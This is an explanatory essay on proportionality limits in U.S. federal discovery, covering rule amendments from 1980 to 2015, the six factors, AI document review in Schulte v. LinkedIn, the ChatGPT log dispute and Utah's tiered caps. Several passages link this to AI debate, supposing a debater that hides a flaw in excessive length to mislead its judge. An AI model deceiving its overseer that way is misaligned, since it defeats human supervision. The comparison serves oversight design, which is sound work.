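# Proportionality limits on discovery after the 2015 federal rules amendments, and length and cost rules for AI debate

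## What discovery is and why its volume came to be limited

Discovery is the stage of a civil lawsuit, before trial, in which each side can require the other to hand over documents and answer questions. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure govern discovery in U.S. federal trial courts. They took effect in 1938 and last changed in 2025, according to U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*. Since December 1, 2015, they have let a party obtain only material that is relevant to a claim or defense and "proportional to the needs of the case", a condition lawyers call proportionality.

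The original rules allowed broad discovery. Their supporters thought that a trial would come closer to the truth if each side had seen the other's evidence beforehand. Judges, practitioners and scholars largely agreed for about three decades, according to *Bold and Persistent Reform* (2017), a history of the amendments in the journal *Judicature*. By the 1970s, many of them thought that discovery cost too much and that lawyers abused it. Most of the later amendments respond to those complaints.

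### From the complaint to the production

A plaintiff starts a case by filing a complaint and serving it on the defendant, who answers it or asks the court to dismiss it. *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery* then requires the lawyers for both sides to confer at least 21 days before the judge holds a scheduling conference or has to issue a scheduling order. They discuss the claims, the chances of settling and the preservation of evidence. With a few exceptions, neither side may seek discovery until the lawyers have conferred. Within 14 days of conferring, they must send the judge a written discovery plan, and each side must give the other some basic information without waiting for a request. This includes the witnesses and documents it may use to support its case.

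A party has to ask for anything else it wants. The side that asks is the requesting party, and the side that must search for the material and hand it over is the responding party. In most cases each side plays both roles.

The document request is the discovery tool that matters most for volume. Under *Rule 34* of the same rules, the requesting party must describe what it wants "with reasonable particularity", by item or by category. The responding party has 30 days to answer in writing, either agreeing to each request or objecting with reasons. The documents it hands over are called its production. Two other tools produce testimony. Interrogatories are written questions, normally no more than 25, that the other party must answer in writing. In a deposition, a lawyer questions a witness under oath before trial while a reporter or a camera records the answers. Each side can normally take 10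 depositions.

Judges see little of discovery. Until 1970, the rules required a party that wanted documents to show a court "good cause" and obtain an order. The Advisory Committee on Civil Rules, a group of judges, lawyers and professors that drafts the rules, then removed both requirements. The Committee observed that most litigants already arranged inspection without a court, relying on a survey in which only about 25 percent of those seeking inspection had filed a motion. Since then, judges have usually become involved only when there is a dispute. The requesting party may file a motion to compel, which asks the court to order the other side to produce what it has withheld, or the responding party may ask for a protective order to narrow or block the request.

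### Over-broad requests and over-production

Suppose a dismissed employee sues her company and asks for every email that any manager sent in the past ten years. The company has to collect the messages, and its lawyers have to read them for relevance and privileged communications. The responding party ordinarily pays for this, so an over-broad request that took ten minutes to write can cost the other side a great deal.

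Suppose the same employee asks only for the records of her own dismissal, and the company sends two million pages that include the one damaging memo. Her lawyers then have to do the reading. Handing over far more than the other side asked for is called over-production, and courts often call it a document dump. A party may do it out of carelessness or because sending everything is cheaper than sorting it. Doing it to hide important documents among unimportant ones is called burying.

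Overbroad requests and excessive productions both increase volume, but they put the cost on opposite sides, and limiting one may not limit the other. A judge who trims the employee's request to two years of email helps the company but does not stop it from answering a narrow request with a warehouse of documents. A sweeping request can also give the responding party an excuse for a sweeping production.

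The rule-makers dealt with the two problems at different times and mostly in different rules. They addressed burying in 1980, in Rule 34, which covers how a party produces documents. They addressed over-broad requests mainly in Rule 26, which sets the scope of discovery, in a series of amendments from 1983 to 2015. One of the 1983 changes reaches both problems. The rule-makers wrote the 2015 limits chiefly to curb over-broad requests, which matters when judging whether those limits reduced burying.

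### The amendments from 1980 to 2006

Complaints about the cost of discovery are nearly as old as the rules. *Are We Insane?*, Judge Grimm's thesis on proportionality, cites a 1951 field study in which lawyers said they liked discovery on the whole, though some criticized its expense and delay as "out of proportion to the value". The modern campaign to limit discovery began in April 1976, when Chief Justice Warren Burger convened the Pound Conference on popular dissatisfaction with the courts and urged the rule-makers to reconsider discovery boldly. The American Bar Association then proposed narrowing the scope of discovery from anything relevant to the "subject matter" of the case to matters relevant to the parties' claims or defenses, capping interrogatories at 30, and giving any party a prompt conference with the judge about discovery.

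The Advisory Committee published all three for comment, and nearly 40 individuals and five bar groups responded with criticism. According to *Bold and Persistent Reform*, opponents of the narrower scope pointed out that the Committee had no evidence that the "subject matter" wording was causing the trouble. The Committee withdrew the scope change and the cap. It wrote in its 1980 Committee Note, the official explanation that accompanies an amendment, that abuse was very serious in certain cases but "not so general" as to justify changing the rules for every case.

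The 1980 package nevertheless contained the one amendment aimed directly at burying. In a 1977 report, a bar committee had told the rule-makers that parties were known "deliberately to mix critical documents with others in the hope of obscuring significance". In response, the Committee added a sentence to Rule 34 about the order in which a responding party must produce its documents. The two-sentence Note on the change gives no count of cases, and the bar committee said only that the practice was "apparently not rare". How common burying was in 1980 is therefore unknown, which makes any later claim of improvement harder to check.

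When the U.S. Supreme Court (1980) adopted the package, Justice Lewis Powell dissented, joined by two colleagues. He did not object to the content of the amendments, but he thought they were "tinkering changes" that would delay real reform while richer parties kept winning by exhausting poorer ones. His dissent discussed scope, delay and expense, and did not mention burying. The two proposals that the Committee had withdrawn eventually became law. An interrogatory cap, lower than the 30 first proposed, was adopted in 1993, and the scope of discovery was narrowed in stages in 2000 and 2015.

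Proportionality entered the rules in 1983, although the rule did not yet use the word. The Committee amended Rule 26 to direct judges to limit discovery that was "unduly burdensome or expensive" in view of the needs of the case, the amount in controversy, the parties' resources and the importance of the issues. In its Note, the Committee named "over-discovery" as the target and complained that district judges had been reluctant to limit discovery. Rule 26(g), added at the same time, required a lawyer to sign every discovery request, response and objection. By signing, the lawyer certified, after a reasonable inquiry, that the paper was not unreasonable or unduly burdensome given the needs of the case. A judge who found a violation had to impose a sanction (a penalty). Of the two changes, only Rule 26(g) addresses evasive responses as well as over-discovery, because the certification covers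 both responses and requests.

Grimm reads the 1983 amendments as an attempt to end the judge's role as a spectator. If so, they had little success, and in 1993 the Committee tried firmer measures. Citing an "information explosion", it capped the number of interrogatories and depositions, and a party could exceed the caps only with the other side's agreement or the court's permission. It also required parties to disclose certain basic information without waiting for a request. That duty was unpopular, and 45 of the 94 federal districts opted out within four years. The 1993 amendments also moved the proportionality factors from the paragraph on scope to one on limitations. In 2015 the Committee concluded that this move may have weakened the factors by accident.

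In 2000 the Committee narrowed what a party could demand without a judge's permission to matters relevant to a claim or defense. A judge could still allow the older, wider "subject matter" discovery for good cause. The Committee also cut back the disclosure duty and limited the length of a deposition. The proportionality limits had been in the rules for seventeen years, but the Committee had heard repeatedly that courts were not applying them "with the vigor that was contemplated", so it added a cross-reference to them, which it called redundant.

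The 2006 amendments dealt with electronic files, which are often easier to search than paper but sometimes sit on old backup media or in systems that are costly to reach. The Committee therefore allowed a responding party to decline to search sources that were "not reasonably accessible because of undue burden or cost", as long as it identified those sources to the other side. If the requesting party challenged the refusal, the responding party had to prove the burden, and even then the judge could order the search if there was good cause.

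### From the Duke conference to December 2015

The complaints continued, and in May 2010 the Advisory Committee brought about 200 judges, lawyers and academics to Duke University to assess civil litigation. Campbell (2015), the judge who had chaired the Committee, reports in *All Aboard* that the participants found the system working reasonably well and saw no need to start over. But they wanted more cooperation between lawyers, more proportionality, earlier management by judges, and a clearer rule on lost electronic data.

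The surveys prepared for the conference differed widely on whether discovery cost too much. The Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, asked lawyers about specific, recently closed cases, and a quarter of them thought discovery had cost too much for their client's stake. When the American Bar Association asked its litigators about litigation in general, 89 percent agreed that costs were disproportionate in small cases and 40 percent in large ones. The Center's figure deserves more weight as a measure of how often the problem arises, because lawyers asked about litigation in general are likely to recall their worst cases. It also fits a remark by Judge John Koeltl, who led the drafting, that surveys of closed cases found an average of about three depositions a side. Expensive discovery seems to be a serious problem in a minority of cases.

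There was less dispute about whether judges enforced the proportionality limits they already had. In three surveys of lawyers, between 61 and 76 percent of respondents agreed that judges did not. Grimm notes, citing the Committee's report to the Chief Justice, that conference participants wanted the existing limit to work and had not asked for new wording on this point.

The Committee chose to move proportionality into Rule 26(b)(1)'s definition of what a party may obtain. Its draft, published in August 2013, drew more than 2,300 written comments, and more than 120 witnesses spoke at hearings in three cities. After revisions, the Judicial Conference, which sets policy for the federal courts, and the Supreme Court approved the package without dissent, and it took effect on December 1, 2015. The amended rule lists six factors for judging proportionality, one of which, the parties' relative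 access to information, is new. The Committee also deleted what was left of "subject matter" discovery, along with a phrase about material "reasonably calculated" to lead to admissible evidence. Lawyers had been citing that phrase as the test of scope, which the Committee thought was wrong.

The 2015 amendments also changed Rule 34. A responding party must now state its objections specifically, give a reasonable date for production, and disclose whether it is withholding documents because of an objection. Campbell explains these requirements as responses to boilerplate objections, long delays and undisclosed withholding. The changes show that the Committee was worried about parties producing too little or too late, and they added nothing to Rule 34 to stop a party from producing too much.

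### The predictions of 2015

Chief Justice John Roberts, in his year-end report for 2015, called the amendments "a big deal". Defense lawyers, whose clients tend to hold most of the documents, welcomed them as relief from overbroad and costly requests, especially for electronic files, and some predicted a revolution in their publications. Plaintiffs' lawyers expected much the same effect. In a civil rights or employment case the employer usually has nearly all the evidence, and they feared that judges would call a request disproportionate before anyone knew what it would turn up. Most academics who wrote about the proposals opposed them, arguing that the changes favored defendants and that no serious data showed undue cost in most federal cases. The survey of closed cases partly supports that last argument.

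Lawyers disagreed about the proposed amendments even within a single organization. A committee of the New York County Lawyers Association endorsed all the proposals in the association's *Report on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, but noted that some committee members were extremely wary of the effect on smaller claimants.

The people who had worked on the amendments were calmer. In a panel discussion printed as *The Nuts and Bolts of the 2015 Discovery Amendments* (2015), Chilton Varner, a trial lawyer and former Committee member, described the proportionality text as "a clarification, rather than a sweeping sea change". The Committee similarly wrote in its Note that the move did not change the existing duties of courts and parties, require the requesting party to address every factor, or permit boilerplate refusals. Yet Campbell also said the intent was to make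 proportionality "unavoidable", and warned that the change would matter only if judges engaged with the parties over how much discovery a case needed. These positions are compatible if the problem was that judges and lawyers had overlooked the old text, as the Committee believed.

Grimm had studied nearly two hundred discovery rulings and surveyed 110 federal judges. He thought that many judges saw their job as resolving disputes and had little training in managing cases. Moving the proportionality language within the rule would not change that, so he expected the amendments to succeed only alongside a serious program of judicial education.

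These forecasts concern how much a requesting party would be able to get. Burying hardly figures in them.

The history may be useful to designers of AI debate, a proposed way to supervise AI in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. A debater with no length limit may be able to hide a flaw where neither its opponent nor the judge will find it, much as a company can hide a memo in two million pages. Designers could respond with length limits or cost rules, and federal rule-makers have been trying and revising such measures since 1980.

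## Deciding how much discovery a case warrants

Since December 2015, Rule 26(b)(1) has required discovery to be "proportional to the needs of the case", judged by six factors (Bennion, 2015, *Everything You Need to Know About The New FRCP Amendments*). The rule sets no numerical limit and does not weight or rank the factors, so two careful judges can reach different limits on the same facts. Magistrate judges handle most discovery disputes, and Shaffer, a Colorado magistrate judge who sat on the Advisory Committee, thought this variation unavoidable. Shaffer (2015) wrote in *The "Burdens" of Applying Proportionality* that proportionality presumes "ad hoc analysis by lawyers and judges" and that the reported decisions offer no bright line.

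### The six factors and the evidence for them

- "The importance of the issues at stake in the action." This factor covers values other than money, such as free speech or freedom from discrimination. A plaintiff can show it from the statute she sues under and from the number of other people the outcome will affect. A $10,000 claim over an unlawful search may justify more discovery than a $10,000 claim over a late delivery.
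- "The amount in controversy." The evidence is the calculation of damages that a plaintiff must disclose early in the case, along with payroll records or verdicts in similar cases. Arthur Miller, who drafted for the Committee in 1983, warned against a "pure dollar test", as Shaffer recounts, because the values at stake can exceed the economics of a case.
- "The parties' relative access to relevant information." A judge needs to know who holds which files and what the requesting party already has or could get elsewhere. Organization charts and early depositions help. The Committee wrote in its Note that the heavier burden often falls on the side with more information, and that this is proper.
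- "The parties' resources." Financial statements and the size of the legal and technical staff bear on this. The Committee cautioned that a rich party does not have to answer unlimited requests and a poor one is not exempt.
- "The importance of the discovery in resolving the issues." The requesting party has to connect the documents to a disputed fact. A witness may have mentioned a meeting that produced minutes, or a small sample from a mailbox may already have turned up something useful.
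- "Whether the burden or expense of the proposed discovery outweighs its likely benefit." The best evidence is a sworn statement from someone who knows the systems, giving the number of mailboxes, the volume of data, how many documents match each search term, and the price of reviewing one.

Privacy is not one of the proportionality factors, but judges usually treat it as a kind of burden. Accounts differ on how much it affected the outcome of the ChatGPT dispute described below.

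### The request and the objection

A modest discovery request is easier to defend as proportional. In a 1985 passage that Shaffer quotes, Judge Wayne Brazil explained that the 1983 rules already required lawyers to consider more than relevance when drafting a request. They also had to decide whether the information had "sufficient potential significance to justify the burden", whether another discovery tool would get it more cheaply, and whether another stage of the case would be a better time to ask. Brazil thought this was a matter of good faith and common sense, and that lawyers in big cases ignored the requirement because they preferred tactical advantage.

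The responding party then answers in writing. Before 2015, responding parties commonly objected that a request was overbroad and unduly burdensome, then promised to produce documents "subject to" those objections. The requesting lawyer could not tell whether the other side had held anything back, and so could not tell whether a motion was worth filing.

The 2015 changes to Rule 34 require each objection to be specific, give its reasons and state whether the party is withholding documents because of it. A party that chooses to produce copies must finish by the date in the request or by another reasonable date that it names in its response, so it cannot make an open-ended promise to produce documents on a rolling basis. The law firm Finnegan quotes the rule-makers' aim as reducing "the potential to impose unreasonable burdens by objections".

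According to the Committee Note, a withholding statement can describe the limits of the party's search instead of listing every document withheld. If a company answers that it will search only email from 2022 and 2023, the requesting party knows that the company has left out earlier email and can decide whether to argue about 2021.

Lawyers can defeat the reform by writing "not proportional to the needs of the case" where they used to write "unduly burdensome". The Committee had ruled this out in its Note, but fifteen months after the rules took effect, Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck in New York was still seeing the old stock objections. In *Fischer v. Forrest* (February 2017), he warned that parties in his court would forfeit every objection except privilege if their responses lacked specific objections or did not make clear whether they were withholding anything. That threat probably matters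 more than the wording of the rule, because a stock objection takes almost no effort to write and, without a penalty, at least delays discovery.

### The conference and the motion

A party that files a motion to compel must certify that it first tried in good faith to settle the matter with the other side. Their discussion works when the lawyers exchange facts. The responding party can bring a count of how many documents each search term matches, and the requesting party can explain which disputed fact it hopes to prove. They can then often agree to drop a term that matches every company newsletter, or to start with two mailboxes and see what turns up.

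The 2015 amendments also let a scheduling order require lawyers to request a conference with the judge before filing a discovery motion. The Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure*, a set of training videos, encourages judges to discuss with the parties how much discovery the case reasonably needs.

If the dispute survives, the judge has to know what each side must show. A company knows how much email it has and what reading it would cost, while the employee suing it knows why she wants the email but often can only guess what is in it. The Committee wrote in its Note, which EDRM's *Rule 26* reprints, that the change did not place on the requesting party the burden of addressing every factor. A party that claims undue burden usually has the best, and perhaps the only, information about it, while a party that claims a request is important should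 be able to explain how the material bears on the issues.

Shortly before the amendment took effect, Shaffer similarly argued that Rule 26(b)(1) merely defines the scope of discovery and puts no burden of proof on either side, although other rules do. For instance, a party that wants a protective order must show good cause.

The courts did not all follow that view. Within about six weeks of the amendment, two magistrate judges had disagreed about which party bears the burden. In *Carr v. State Farm* (December 2015), David Horan in Texas held that the burden remained on the party resisting discovery, which must object specifically and show why the request is disproportionate. In *Gilead Sciences v. Merck* (January 2016), Paul Grewal in California wrote that the party seeking discovery must show proportionality "before anything else". Both approaches require discovery to be proportional, and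 *Proportionality Today* (2016), a review of early rulings, notes that "relevancy alone is no longer sufficient".

The disagreement matters most when neither side brings evidence, since a judge who has evidence from both can weigh it. Under Horan's approach, a company that offers no cost figures has to produce the documents, while under Grewal's, an employee who cannot explain the value of documents she has never seen does not get them. The Note's division of labor seems better than either approach because each side is responsible for facts it can supply.

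Responding parties often assert that a search would be enormously expensive without giving a volume, hourly rate or vendor's quote. Hollingsworth LLP's *10 Years After the Rule Changes on Proportionality* (2025) urges corporate defendants to address each factor and provide "hard evidence of cost and burden" where they can. The firm represents defendants, so its advice suggests that they have been omitting this evidence. It also complains that many courts still do not work through the six factors. The two failures may reinforce each other, since a judge without figures has little to analyze.

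### An invented case with numbers

In this invented example, a company fires a warehouse scheduler, and she sues. She claims it fired her for reporting unpaid overtime, and her lost pay and other damages come to $150,000. She asks for every email that eight managers sent or received in the past five years.

Each mailbox holds 40,000 messages from those years, spread evenly, so the request covers 320,000 messages. The company's reviewers cost $75 an hour and read 50 messages an hour, so each message costs $1.50 to review. Its lawyers have tested search terms that match one message in five.

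| What the company would review | Messages | Cost | Share of the $150,000 claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight mailboxes, five years | 320,000 | $480,000 | 320% |
| Eight mailboxes, one year | 64,000 | $96,000 | 64% |
| Eight mailboxes, one year, search terms | 12,800 | $19,200 | 13% |
| Three mailboxes, one year, search terms | 4,800 | $7,200 | 5% |

Suppose first that the employee still has most of the email about her complaint. Her supervisor has testified that he and two colleagues made the decision to dismiss her, and both colleagues confirm this. A judge would probably order discovery from their three mailboxes for the year around the dismissal, at a cost of $7,200. The other five managers may have something relevant, but nothing suggests that it would settle a disputed fact.

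In another version of the case, the numbers are the same but all the evidence about motive is in the company's mailboxes. The managers discussed the dismissal only among themselves, the employee has no copies, and her supervisor cannot remember who first raised it. The parties' relative access to information and the importance of the discovery now both favor her, and a judge could reasonably order a search of all eight mailboxes for $19,200. The law she relies on also protects other workers who report violations, which is a reason to tolerate a higher cost than in a private contract dispute.

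The search terms need more scrutiny in this version too, because the employee cannot know what words the managers used for her. A judge could order the company to read a random 1,000 of the 51,200 messages that the terms missed, for $1,500. If the sample contains messages about the dismissal, the terms need widening. If it contains none, the employee has a decent reason to stop asking for more. A judge would be unlikely to order the $480,000 review in either version, since most of it covers years in which nothing happened to her.

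The percentages are only a guide. No rule sets an acceptable ratio of discovery cost to claim value, and a claim for a court order rather than money has no obvious dollar value to use in that ratio.

A judge short of time might skip all this and order four mailboxes, halfway between the eight requested and the company's offer of none. If a judge always awards the midpoint between request *R* and offer *O*, the award is (*R* + *O*)/2, and each additional mailbox requested adds half a mailbox to the award. An employee who needs three mailboxes and expects an offer of none should then ask for six, because asking for three would get her one and a half. The company has a similar reason to offer none. Both sides learn to exaggerate, and lawyers who read the rule carefully do worst.

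It is hard to know how often judges split the difference, because a midpoint ruling can also be the correct one and few judges would write that they had done so. The numerical caps on interrogatories and depositions avoid this kind of bargaining, but the federal rules don't limit the number or breadth of document requests. A judge can weaken the incentive by ruling separately on each mailbox and giving a reason, so that she can reject padded items individually. She can also tell the parties that she will adopt whichever final proposal is more reasonable, which makes an extreme proposal risky.

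### Whether AI review removes the burden argument

The company's objection in that example depends mainly on the cost of reading the messages, which generative AI is reducing. If a tool could read each message for 15 cents, the scheduler's original request would cost $48,000 instead of $480,000, and the objection would be much weaker. In 2015 the Committee wrote that courts and parties should be willing to consider cheaper methods of searching as reliable ones became available. A requesting party can therefore fairly argue that a request that was disproportionate in 2015 no longer is.

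LinkedIn subscribers made a version of that argument in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case in the Northern District of California in which they claim that LinkedIn monopolized its market and overcharged them. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* gives the most detailed account of the dispute. In May 2026 LinkedIn disclosed that it would narrow its employees' files with 25 search strings, then use Relativity aiR, a tool built on a large language model, to decide which of the remaining 204,444 documents were responsive, meaning that they answered a request. People would check samples from each category.

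The plaintiffs wanted LinkedIn to drop the search strings and run the tool on the complete files of all 19 custodians, the employees whose files were at issue. They also wanted statistics on how well the review worked. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied all of these demands in an order signed on June 30, 2026.

Beeler found that the complete files of two custodians came to about 800 gigabytes and that the files of all 19 would total several terabytes. A company must process and host that data before any tool can read it, and people must still do some of the review afterwards. She held that narrowing the files with search terms first was reasonable and proportional, as other judges had held for earlier kinds of review software. The plaintiffs had objected to narrowing in general, but she required evidence that particular search strings were missing documents. She ordered the two sides to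 confer about the strings within 21 days. According to New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026), the ruling applied a settled principle that the responding party is generally best placed to choose how to search its own data.

Defense lawyers liked the result. One analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, describes AI as making discovery faster and sometimes cheaper but not free, and argues that companies reasonably use it to cut costs rather than to widen the scope of discovery. Beeler's reasons support the first claim more than the second. She weighed the volumes in one case and, as ComplexDiscovery points out, did not hold that falling AI costs can never change the balance. Her order does not bind other courts. A requesting party with a smaller data set, a specific gap in the search strings and a vendor's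 price quote would have a better argument than these plaintiffs had.

Her ruling on the statistics is harder to defend. The plaintiffs wanted, among other things, LinkedIn's estimate of elusion, the share of documents marked non-responsive that are actually responsive. The invented company's sample of 1,000 messages would measure elusion. Beeler treated the demand as "discovery on discovery", which courts disfavor unless the requesting party can point to a specific deficiency in the production. She also held that the case's agreed protocol required LinkedIn to disclose only that it was using such a tool. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes her as finding that the number of documents "alone does not warrant" the request.

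Without this rule, every large case could turn into a second lawsuit about the quality of the search. But only LinkedIn has the data to measure elusion, so the plaintiffs must show a gap before they may see the numbers that would best reveal one. They can still look for missing email threads or compare the production with documents from other sources, but either would take a lot of work. A designer of AI debate faces the same choice when deciding whether a debater must name the exact faulty step in its opponent's argument before the judge will count the objection.

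DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) calls *Schulte* the first federal court ruling to accept generative AI for making the final decision on each document, but notes that neither the plaintiffs nor the court questioned this use. *Schulte* is therefore weak authority on whether such decisions are accurate enough.

### Twenty million ChatGPT logs

In the copyright cases against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the parties reversed the usual discovery positions. The requesting parties wanted all the material, and OpenAI offered to sort through it for them.

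*The New York Times* and other news organizations claim, among other things, that ChatGPT reproduces their articles in its answers. In May 2024 they asked for chat logs related to their content. OpenAI (2025) gives its side of what followed in a brief to the district judge. The company stores old conversations in compressed form and must unpack them to search them, so the parties agreed to use a sample. The news organizations proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, and OpenAI offered up to 20 million. The news organizations asked the court for 120 million, then accepted 20 million.

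A sample has to be large here because the events of interest are so rare. The brief cites the news organizations' own estimate that between 0.001 and 0.006 percent of conversations have particular relevance to their claims. In 20 million conversations that is between 200 and 1,200. The parties had discussed sample size in terms of Cochran's formula, a standard statistical tool:

n = z²p(1 − p)/e²

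Here *n* is the sample size, *p* the expected proportion, *e* the margin of error, and *z* a number set by the desired confidence, 1.96 for 95 percent. At the low estimate of *p*, 0.001 percent, the proposed sample of 20 million conversations would give an estimate accurate to within about 14 percent of its own value. The margin would be about 6 percent for the proposal of 120 million and a little under 2 percent for 1.4 billion. This is a rough calculation from the published figures, and neither side is known to have put it to the court. It shows why the extra volume was hard to justify, since seventy times as much data, with most of the processing cost that goes with it, would have cut the margin by a factor of about eight.

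The parties had agreed on a sample of 20 million conversations but not on how it would be used. OpenAI says it expected to search the sample and produce the relevant conversations. In October 2025 the news organizations moved to compel production of all 20 million, saying OpenAI had gone back on an agreement.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang granted the motion in a two-page *Order* on November 7, 2025. She wrote that production was appropriate whether or not the parties had agreed to it, and that OpenAI had not explained why its users' privacy needed more than the existing protective order and the removal of identifying details from every log. She also cited a case against Anthropic, another AI company, in which a California judge had ordered production of an entire sample of 5 million records. The order does not mention proportionality or any of the six factors, and OpenAI complained about the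 omission.

In December, when OpenAI asked her to reconsider, Wang addressed proportionality. By the company's account, she found that logs reproducing the plaintiffs' works were relevant to their claims, that the other logs were relevant to OpenAI's defenses, and that production would impose a "minimal burden" on the company and its users. The relevance of the other logs explains why she did not limit production to the 200 to 1,200 conversations. OpenAI argues that its use of the articles was fair, and how people otherwise use ChatGPT bears on that argument.

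The finding of minimal burden also makes sense because OpenAI had already spent about two and a half months unpacking the logs and stripping identifying details. With most of the work done, it could no longer argue strongly that production would be burdensome. A responding party that wants to preserve a burden objection should raise it before doing the work.

OpenAI's better arguments concerned privacy. It argued that removing names and phone numbers does not make a conversation about someone's immigration status or finances harmless. It also pointed out that Wang had earlier refused to make the *Times* hand over its own logs, which contained the same kind of private material. OpenAI proposed a narrower method in which the parties would find relevant conversations with search terms and text matching, and study the others through summary data without reading them.

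District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on January 5, 2026. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that Wang had relied on three safeguards: the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order. Belanger (2026), in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, reports that Stein also rejected OpenAI's argument that the court should have chosen the least burdensome method. Under that ruling, a request can be proportional even if a less burdensome one would have produced most of the same evidence.

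A district judge overturns a magistrate judge's discovery order only for clear error or a mistake of law. Stein found Wang's rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Another magistrate judge might have adopted OpenAI's method and also been upheld. Few discovery rulings get even this much review, so the magistrate judge's first view of a dispute usually decides it.

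On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Logs from that period are more likely to contain copied passages, which is a good argument for their importance. But the order covers more than four times as many logs as the earlier sample, and Wang left her full reasons to a later opinion.

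## Using fixed caps and automatic disclosure instead of a standard

A judge uses the six proportionality factors to decide how much discovery a case needs after learning about that case. Rule-makers set a numerical cap in advance for every case, and it applies unless the parties agree to a different number or a judge allows one. Most length limits in AI debate are also numerical caps set in advance.

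Applying the standard takes work each time, because lawyers have to gather evidence and a magistrate judge may have to read it. A cap takes almost no work in a case that fits it, because the lawyers only have to count. But a cap set for the typical lawsuit will be too low for some cases, and their lawyers must go to the judge anyway. It will be too high for many small cases, and their lawyers may use the whole allowance because it is there.

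Lawyers evade a standard by exaggerating, either padding a request or inflating the cost of answering it. They can evade a cap while staying within it by putting more into each unit. A lawyer limited to 25 questions can write 25 long ones with several parts each, which is why the federal rule counts "discrete subparts" separately, and why lawyers argue about which subparts are discrete. Lawyers can also switch to a discovery tool that has no cap. If the cap depends on something a party reports about itself, such as the size of its claim, the party can change what it reports. Utah has some data on this last method.

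### The federal caps and the 2013 proposals

The federal rules limit each party to 25 interrogatories to each other party, each side to 10 depositions, and each deposition to one day of seven hours. A judge can allow more if the extra discovery is proportional, and must extend a deposition if the lawyer needs more time to question the witness fairly.

All three caps restrict the party asking for information. They do not limit how much the responding party may hand over, and they may even help a party that hides important documents among many others. A lawyer who receives two million pages often learns which ones matter by questioning the people who wrote them, but the deposition cap limits how many of those people she can question.

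In its August 2013 draft, the Advisory Committee proposed lowering existing caps and adding the first federal cap on requests for admission, which are written statements that the other side must admit or deny.

| | Cap in force | Proposed in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Interrogatories to each party | 25 | 15 |
| Depositions per side | 10 | 5 |
| Length of each deposition | 7 hours | 6 hours |
| Requests for admission | none | 25 |
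| Document requests | none | none |

Together, the two deposition changes would have cut each side's time from 70 hours to 30. The Committee had also considered a cap of 25 document requests but dropped it before publication. Such a cap would be easy to get around, since a single request for "all documents concerning the plaintiff" can cover more than 25 narrow ones.

The Committee based its case for the lower limits partly on the surveys of closed cases, which found an average of about three depositions a side. A limit of five would not affect most lawyers, and the rest would have to explain early on why they needed more. The Committee stressed that the limits were starting points that a judge could raise.

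Many commenters, especially plaintiffs' lawyers, replied that the existing limits worked and that judges would come to treat five depositions as all a case deserved. An employee who needed to question six managers would need the judge's permission or the employer's consent, and the employer could ask for something in return. In 2014 the Committee withdrew all four proposals and kept the proportionality standard.

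The average of three depositions supports the opponents' argument at least as much as the Committee's. If most cases stay well under a limit, the limit saves nothing in them. It affects only the unusual cases, and a figure based on the typical case is a poor guide to those. The unusual cases include the very expensive ones but also those with the best reasons for more discovery, and only a judge looking at the case can tell them apart.

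The Committee also heard about Utah, which had gone much further by combining a proportionality standard, numerical caps based on the amount in dispute, and a broad duty to disclose evidence without being asked. According to IAALS, a legal reform institute at the University of Denver, a trial judge there named Derek Pullan wrote to the Committee near the end of the comment period with early results from Utah's new system.

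### Utah's tiers

Utah's rules had gradually come to mirror the federal ones. After three years of debate, the state's rules committee concluded that this was a mistake (National Center for State Courts, 2015). The committee thought the federal rules suited complex cases with large sums at stake, and that the state's courts had become "unavailable for many people because they cannot afford it".

The committee's draft drew some of the same objections that federal rule-makers would hear two years later. In a comment published with Utah Courts' *Rules of Civil Procedure* (2011), Jefferson Gross predicted that lawyers would use proportionality as "another excuse not to provide discovery", and that disputes over what was proportional would lead to more motions and "extraordinary delay". The reform took effect on November 1, 2011.

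Under the new rules a case falls into one of three tiers according to the amount the plaintiff claims. These were the allowances in 2011:

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount claimed | $50,000 or less | Between $50,000 and $300,000, or no money claim | $300,000 or more |
| Interrogatories | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Document requests | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Requests for admission | 5 | 10 | 20 |
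| Hours of depositions (fact witnesses) | 3 | 15 | 30 |
| Days to finish fact discovery | 120 | 180 | 210 |

Even the top tier allows less than half of the 70 deposition hours available in federal court. The dismissed warehouse scheduler's $150,000 claim in the earlier example would be in Tier 2.

Parties who want more discovery must file an agreement or a motion. Either way, they must certify that the extra discovery is proportional and that their clients have approved a discovery budget. This is a sensible check on lawyers who bill by the hour, since the client sees the price before the work begins. Utah also put the burden of showing proportionality on the party seeking discovery. Magistrate Judge Grewal later did the same in California, but the federal Committee declined to.

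Without waiting for a request, each party must hand over the documents and physical evidence it may offer at trial, name its witnesses, and describe what it expects each to say. A party that fails to disclose something in time cannot use it. In 2014 Utah's Court of Appeals held that judges must exclude expert witnesses disclosed late even if the party did not act in bad faith.

Utah also changed how judges resolve discovery disputes. A lawyer files a statement of no more than four pages instead of a full motion to compel. The other side has five days to respond under the same page limit, and the judge then holds a hearing by telephone. The discovery deadlines keep running in the meantime, so lawyers gain less by starting a dispute.

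### What happened in Utah's courts

The evaluators compared 52,649 cases filed in the first half of 2011, before the reform, with 47,513 filed in the first half of 2012. They followed both groups until the end of June 2014. Most of their analysis covers cases in which the defendant filed an answer, about 9,500 in the first group and 7,600 in the second, because the others rarely involve discovery. They also surveyed lawyers and held focus groups with 15 judges.

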